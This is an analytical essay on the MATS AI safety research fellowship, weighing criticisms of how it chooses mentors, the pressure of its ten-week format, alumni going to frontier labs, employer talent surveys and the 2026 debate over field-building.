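However, the committee can't show that the overall mix of research is right, because MATS selects its advisors from people with standing in the field. If most of the field is mistaken, most of the advisors will be too, and their agreement adds little evidence. Gillen's alternative is also difficult, because MATS would have to overrule the experts in favor of a minority view and find a way to choose that view. Akash wanted more governance and Gillen wants more research on the core technical problems,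 and MATS can't give the same places to both. Lermen imagined putting someone as opinionated as Soares in charge, guessed that Soares would remove 80% of the mentors and cut the program to 10 or 20 people, and wasn't sure this would work well.

Habryka's complaint that almost nobody on the staff is a great researcher matters most here. MATS broadly accepts the description. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* says that Amplifiers, who are strongest at managing and communicating, run most organizations of this kind, including MATS. MATS designed the chain of trust so that it could make reasonable decisions without an expert on staff for every kind of research. But the staff still choose the advisors and settle the borderline cases, and they need some understanding of the research to notice when an advisor is wrong. MATS seems to agree, because the 2026 job notice asks for excellent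 judgment about research quality, though it lists a PhD or similar research experience as desirable but not essential.

Evidence about how much this matters day to day is limited. After the winter 2023–24 program, 40% of the mentors who had worked with a research manager suggested that their manager could use more research experience, though all but one of the mentors who answered would have kept the same manager. Habryka was more worried about the program's direction, which a survey about project support doesn't measure.

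### Ten weeks to produce something

Tsvi argued in the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem* (2024) that different mentors would not remove the pressure of a short program. In the post, Wentworth claimed that most alignment researchers work on easy problems and avoid the hard ones. Someone in the comments joked that a physicist in the discussion had nothing to lose from MATS, since even a useless project wouldn't make the physicist's work less useful.

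Tsvi replied that the physicist could lose energy and hope, and that the pull toward streetlighting would continue after the program ended. Tsvi said the alternative, a grant for thinking from scratch, would cost $30,000 a year. Tsvi compared this to scratching a lottery ticket, because each person has a small chance of thinking in a way that leads to an understanding of powerful minds.

Tsvi's proposal is cheap, since $30,000 would pay the winter 2027 stipend for less than five months. But most long shots fail, and Tsvi gave no estimate of how many people would have to try. A defender of MATS, apparently Kidd, replied that good mentors and peers who attack your ideas are incredibly valuable to a new researcher. In the same reply, the defender accepted Tsvi's complaint about early grant applications and said that some fellows should have one or two years of unconditional funding to explore.

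Fellows give up different things to join MATS. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 cohort what they would most likely have done otherwise, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% said independent alignment research with a mentor, and 21% said work at a technology company on something other than alignment. Tsvi's argument applies best to the 24%, although some of them would surely have run experiments on their own. For the rest, MATS mostly replaced a job, a course or supervised research.

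Someone who helped run the winter 2023–24 MATS program described fellows as "incredibly time crunched" in a comment under the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. That winter, MATS ran seven weekly discussions on AI strategy, covering topics such as how hard alignment is and how to prioritize research. The typical fellow went to four, and more than half of fellows wanted fewer discussions. One said it became much harder to spare half a day for them as deadlines approached. MATS then made the discussions opt-in.

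MATS also noticed that fewer fellows saw their publication record as an obstacle at the end of the program than at the start. It took this to mean that they had focused on publishable projects instead of repeatedly changing direction or doing research they couldn't publish. MATS reported this as an improvement on the previous summer, but Tsvi would see it as a sign of the problem, since someone thinking from scratch should expect to change direction often.

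The extension relieves some of this pressure. In winter 2023–24, 50 of the 63 fellows applied for it, and MATS had accepted 36 of them (57% of the cohort) when it reported the results. More recently, about 75% of fellows have been accepted. The 2023–24 fellows also had to look for outside funding, which MATS considered when deciding on extensions. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, funded 30 of the 42 fellows who applied to it. MATS now offers $8,000 a month for computing on top of the extension stipend, so the early grant application that Tsvi complained about is probably less of a burden.

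Even so, a fellow has to impress people within about ten weeks to get the longer period. This applies to theory fellows too. MATS expects them to produce something concrete by the end of the main program, but it accepts a conceptual write-up and expects many of them to keep refining their results afterwards.

The mentor who found most of the posters shallow acknowledged that deep scientific work is hard to finish in three months, but complained that few projects seemed to be heading that way. The mentor named one fellow, Tom Ringstrom, as an exception who was trying to do deep and rigorous work, but disagreed with Ringstrom's core assumptions.

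It was too early to know how the plan would go when this mentor described choosing fellows who would be happy just to think. Success would also be hard to recognize. The mentor believes the 2017 internship encouraged deeper thinking later on, but finds it hard to say how much credit it deserves. A program that has to justify itself to funders every year can't easily cite results like that.

Few mentors seem to offer such an arrangement. A newcomer to AI with no PhD or coding skills wrote in reply that it had been incredibly difficult to find a mentor who would make room for just thinking about intelligence, and that most seemed to want to test very specific hypotheses.

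Other programs support this kind of research. When Habryka said that a fellowship built around understanding intelligence could be exciting, a reader replied that it sounded like PIBBSS. Kidd has helped fund PIBBSS and explained why in a post, which is linked by Into AI Safety, a podcast that interviewed him. Dovetail, an agent foundations research group, offered a fellowship in graduate-level mathematics in 2026 to people living in the UK. It runs for ten weeks, with an extension if funding allows.

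## What employers want and whether it is a good guide

MATS asked fellows which organizations they would like to meet at its winter 2023–24 career fair, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were the most popular choices. Akash, the commenter who wanted more governance mentors, found this striking and suspected that most fellows could do more good elsewhere, such as at a government AI safety institute, METR (a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do) or a new organization.

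Kidd thought the fellows' research topics explained most of their preference for frontier labs. Interpretability, oversight and control made up 61% of the cohort's research, and some of the best teams in those areas work at frontier labs. Fellows seemed to like the idea of a job at a government institute, he said, but they wanted to continue the research they had started. He also warned against reading much into the survey, because MATS had asked fellows whom to invite to a fair and so learned little about who might want to found an organization.

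Akash replied that cause and effect probably run both ways, since some people choose a topic because they want to work at a lab. Akash also said that MATS's own choices shaped those interests, and pointed to ERA, which had given two-thirds of its places to governance and technical governance. Labs can attract and pay good researchers much more easily than governments can, so Akash asked whether MATS should really be "an upskilling program for the scaling labs".

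Neel Nanda, who admitted to an obvious bias as a Google DeepMind employee, defended the fellows' preferences. He argued that whoever builds AI as capable as people will need an excellent alignment team, and that some research requires direct access to the newest models. He also thought that labs were better places for a beginner to learn engineering, and that inexperienced researchers who start organizations usually fail. His defense applied only to safety teams, and he agreed that it would be bad if fellows were joining teams that make AI more capable.

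Nanda makes a good case that labs need strong safety teams, but Akash had asked where one more person would help most. If a lab would have filled the job anyway, MATS's contribution is only the difference between its fellow and the next-best candidate. Kidd expected a larger contribution, because a better applicant pool probably leads labs to hire more safety researchers in total.

### Mentors' ratings of commitment

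Kidd accepted that some fellows might want lab jobs partly for the money and status. As evidence that most had better motives, he cited mentors' ratings of how committed the winter 2023–24 fellows were to reducing AI risk. The median was 8 out of 10, and 85% of fellows scored at least 6. A 5 meant that the fellow was partly motivated but might switch to something else if the work became too inconvenient.

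Another commenter pointed out that many of these mentors worked at labs or closely with them. People who took that path themselves are poor judges of whether fellows join labs for prestige. Kidd then separated the ratings by whether the mentor worked at a lab. Lab mentors gave an average of 7.3 and other mentors 8.0. Lab mentors had supervised 63% of the fellows rated 5 or lower and 27% of those rated 6 or higher.

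Kidd concluded that lab mentors were stricter, had less committed fellows, or probably both. The commenter thought less committed fellows were a much more likely explanation than stricter mentors.

These figures can't show whether lab mentors' fellows are less committed, because the 0.7-point gap may partly reflect how strictly each group of mentors rates. If lab mentors rate half a point more strictly than others, the real gap is only 0.2 points, but if they rate 0.3 points more generously, it is a full point. MATS could measure the difference in strictness by having both groups of mentors rate the same fellows. The group is also small, since 15% of a cohort of 63 is about nine people.

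Even an accurate rating would not answer Akash's question, because someone can care a great deal about AI risk and still be wrong about where to work. The commenter had a similar concern about lab researchers, whose jobs depend on not believing that their lab does harm. Kidd sympathized with the worry that well-meaning young researchers might drift from their values at a lab or find it hard to raise the alarm. MATS planned to hold a workshop on lab safety culture that summer.

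### Where alumni went

MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs in 2024, and 72 (46%) replied. Kidd has since given two sets of figures in comments, one in November 2025 on *AI safety undervalues founders* and one in March 2026 on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. "Capabilities" here means work that makes AI systems more powerful.

| Date | Basis | Safety work | Capabilities work |
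| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 72 survey respondents | 78% (49% employed or interning, 29% independent) | 1.4% |
| November 2025 | Kidd's estimate for all alumni | 80%, including 22% at for-profit companies | About 2%, counting frontier labs only |
| March 2026 | Kidd, from MATS's career data | 8 jobs | for every 1 job |

The 1.4% is one person. MATS later disclosed two more alumni working on capabilities, who had answered too late to be counted. Two of the three worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) at Anthropic, one of them alongside alignment work. The third described the job as helping startups that boost AI safety, so the category doesn't cleanly separate capabilities work from safety work.

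The 2024 survey and Kidd's 2026 ratio are not directly comparable, so they do not establish that alumni have moved toward capabilities. The survey found about 35 people employed in alignment for every one in capabilities, but it covered early cohorts and missed more than half of their members, and people who have left the field are probably less likely to answer. Kidd's ratio draws on career records, but he did not say how many people it covers or which jobs count as capabilities. If 80% of alumni had safety jobs, a ratio of 8 to 1 would put about 10% in capabilities. His earlier estimate of 2% could then also be right only if most of those people worked outside the frontier labs.

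The November figures weaken the charge that MATS mainly staffs the labs. Kidd first wrote that 27% of alumni working in safety were at frontier labs, then corrected this to 27% at for-profit companies of any kind, or 22% of all alumni. For-profit companies include safety startups, so by his estimates no more than about a quarter of alumni were doing safety or capabilities work at frontier labs.

Kidd also estimated that a program could produce about 100 capabilities researchers for every safety researcher before it did more harm than good, though he thought 10 was also a reasonable guess. Far fewer people work on safety than on capabilities, so each new safety researcher should matter more. At eight safety researchers for every capabilities researcher, MATS would do net harm only if one capabilities researcher did more damage than eight safety researchers did good. Someone who thinks most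 safety work at labs achieves almost nothing could believe that, which is why the ratio is unlikely to persuade Habryka.

Alumni credit MATS with training them and making them easier to hire. Of the 123 alumni who answered a MATS survey in late 2025, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The survey was voluntary, and alumni who had done well were probably more likely to respond. The references may help explain where fellows go to work, since a fellow whose mentor works at a lab leaves with a recommendation from someone that lab already trusts.

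### What organizations say they need

MATS defends its emphasis on experiments mainly by saying that the field is short of people who can carry out research. It based this claim partly on 31 interviews for *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, which ranked what each type of organization wanted.

| Type of organization | Wanted most | Wanted next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety teams at frontier labs | Iterators | Amplifiers |
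| Technical safety organizations with under 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical safety organizations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Labs had a large backlog of experiments, along with questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. Most small organizations existed to pursue one founder's idea and had little use for another Connector. Universities also wanted Iterators most, but they valued Connectors more than labs or small organizations did. One of the people behind the study said that many interviewees asked for about 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors.

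One reader objected that asking existing organizations how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. The study's findings support this objection. If most small organizations grew out of one Connector's idea, their Iterators have jobs because of that person, even though none of these organizations is advertising for a second Connector. MATS replied that it had deliberately said little about founding new organizations.

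Counting vacancies understates the need for managers too. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that managers were the most important people it was trying to hire. Someone on MATS's side replied that one manager makes room for 5 to 10 more Iterators, so a cohort should still contain many more Iterators than managers.

MATS repeated the exercise in late 2025, when John Teichman conducted 23 interviews. Technical employers still strongly preferred Iterators, but most expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the daily work of running experiments. Employers also expected to need fewer junior people for technical tasks within two to five years. Senior engineers already got much more out of AI coding tools, because they noticed badly designed code that junior engineers often accepted. MATS added that training people to set research agendas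 might do more good than training more people to work on existing ones.

This is a forecast by employers, and MATS describes the study as a synthesis of impressions. The 2024 interviewees disagreed about future needs. When a reader asked how well the 2024 study had held up, the reply was that MATS had not formally checked, but the predictions seemed to point in the right direction.

If the forecast is roughly right, MATS can't choose new fellows by what employers want today. Someone who joins in January 2027 and takes a 12-month extension will finish around April 2028, after the two years are up. MATS also says Connectors develop slowly, because they learn to reason about AI safety mostly by doing it, in conversation with experts who have little time. A program would therefore need to start training them before employers ask for them.

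The forecast gives less support to agent foundations. In MATS's usage, most Connectors can design and run experiments, which they choose based on their own theories. MATS said labs were looking for a mixture of Connector and Iterator, or at least Iterators with extremely good research taste. Kidd expected demand for Connectors to rise because AI agents would make theoretical ideas easier to test. A mathematician whose work nobody can test for ten years might have as much trouble getting hired in 2028 as now.

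### Whether ideas or people are scarce

Habryka had warned that following demand would pull MATS toward the richest employers. He added that a program others treat as a hiring pipeline comes under huge pressure to produce "line-worker talent", because big, growing organizations need so much of it. The field may need leaders just as badly, but it has few vacancies for them. Habryka also doubted that MATS's three archetypes capture much that matters, so more Connectors in a cohort might not satisfy him.

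A commenter under Kidd's post described how this pressure reaches nonprofits. Unlike a normal startup, which learns from its customers whether it is doing something useful, a safety nonprofit has to rely on funders, the labs, and what people in the Bay Area find prestigious, and the labs influence the other two. A skeptic could ask why scarce charitable money should make recruitment easier for some of the richest companies in the world. Kidd liked the comment and said that MATS tries to counter the problem by seeking variety among its mentors and advisors and requiring people to declare conflicts of interest.

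The two sides in the argument over Lermen's post disagreed about whether the field has enough good ideas, but they could both be right. A lab may have 500 experiments worth running, none of which would show how to align a system much smarter than people. Hiring more Iterators would get those experiments done faster, but it would bring a solution closer only if the results suggested better ideas.

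Some people expect that. The MATS interviewer who reported the requests for 50 Iterators compared AI safety to physics just after relativity, when, in a line attributed to Paul Dirac, "second-rate physicists could do first-rate work". A reader had suggested that 100 people working on interpretability would already have made most of the easy discoveries. The interviewer thought it would take far more people, but also said that five Iterators, an Amplifier and a Connector would achieve more together than 30 Iterators. The advice to train Iterators was meant for at least the next few months, not as a permanent rule.

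Kidd thinks several existing agendas, including control, oversight and interpretability, could make good use of many more people. If the main shortage is of ideas, he would fund more long shots, through prizes and programs that help people develop new agendas, and would recruit widely because most smart people work outside the field. Those are sensible responses, but a shortage of ideas would also be a reason to select fellows for originality, which a coding test doesn't measure.

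Another reader doubted that anyone can find the most neglected problems by asking around. The reader argued that a new organization is worth founding when everyone else has missed something, and people can't report what they have missed. Kidd disagreed, saying that many founders and funders keep long lists of things they wish someone would build. Those lists would help with gaps that experts already know about, but they would not help much if, as Gillen believes, most of the field has its priorities wrong.

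Other evidence suggests that the field does not simply lack people who want to run experiments. Kidd reported that applications from would-be fellows were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of researchers working in the field grew only 1.25-fold. At those rates, applications would increase almost sixfold in three years, while the number of working researchers would about double. The interviews from late 2025 suggest that this gap exists because organizations have too few senior people to supervise newcomers, so they hire those who need little supervision. Some employers complained that three-month projects are often too short to show who can work independently and who does well only under close supervision. Employers therefore want more of the independent judgment that Habryka finds lacking, although they may want it for different purposes.

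### The 2026 argument over field-building

Asya Bergal works at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, on the team that funds MATS. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal argued that many people about to join safety organizations would do more good by starting or joining programs that bring others into the field. Someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety roughly doubles their contribution.

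The argument depends on whether programs change careers. In a 2023 survey of 329 people who were doing, or seemed likely to do, valuable work on global catastrophic risks, 60% named something that Bergal's team funded among their four biggest influences. Only six named MATS, but the answers mostly reflected 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new and small. Bergal warned that the sample came partly from the programs and that respondents knew who was asking.

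Bergal also collected individual accounts. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, said the organization "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", where he developed its agenda and found early staff. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said MATS had helped produce a huge amount of safety research that he was glad existed.

One reader argued in the comments that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were founded, loosely speaking, as a result of earlier efforts to get people to worry about AI, and that field-building had probably done much more harm than good if those companies were counted. Habryka did not go that far. He said that anyone who blames field-building for the labs should also credit it for a community that has long worried publicly about these dangers and that people now turn to for advice.

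Habryka thought that some field-building is predictably very good and some predictably very bad. When someone asked how to tell them apart, he offered a rough test: bad programs mostly send people to places where they have incentives to build more powerful AI or gain power for themselves, while good programs put people in positions where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening and to be accurate about it. The test concerns incentives, so a theorist at a frontier lab could fail it and someone who runs experiments at an independent nonprofit could pass. MATS sends people to both kinds of organization, and Habryka did not say in that exchange whether it would pass.

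Bergal's survey can't address his point, because Bergal surveyed people whose work already seemed valuable. It would probably have missed the person another commenter described a few months earlier. That commenter had helped with recruiting workshops for MIRI, an AI safety research institute, between 2018 and 2020. The commenter's clearest effect on any participant was to win over one who had been uninterested in AI safety. That participant then left an unrelated job and went to work on capabilities at OpenAI. The commenter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm.

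Bergal accepted that field-building can do harm, for instance by giving influence to people who make things worse, but judged that the benefits had probably been much larger. Bergal also argued that AI now attracts so much money and interest from elsewhere that safety programs can do little to speed it up. This is a strong reply to the worry about alumni working on capabilities, since labs can recruit for those jobs from the whole technology industry. It doesn't answer Habryka's other objection, that labs pressure their safety researchers to understate the danger. If he is right, that harm grows with every safety researcher who joins a lab, even if none of them works on capabilities.
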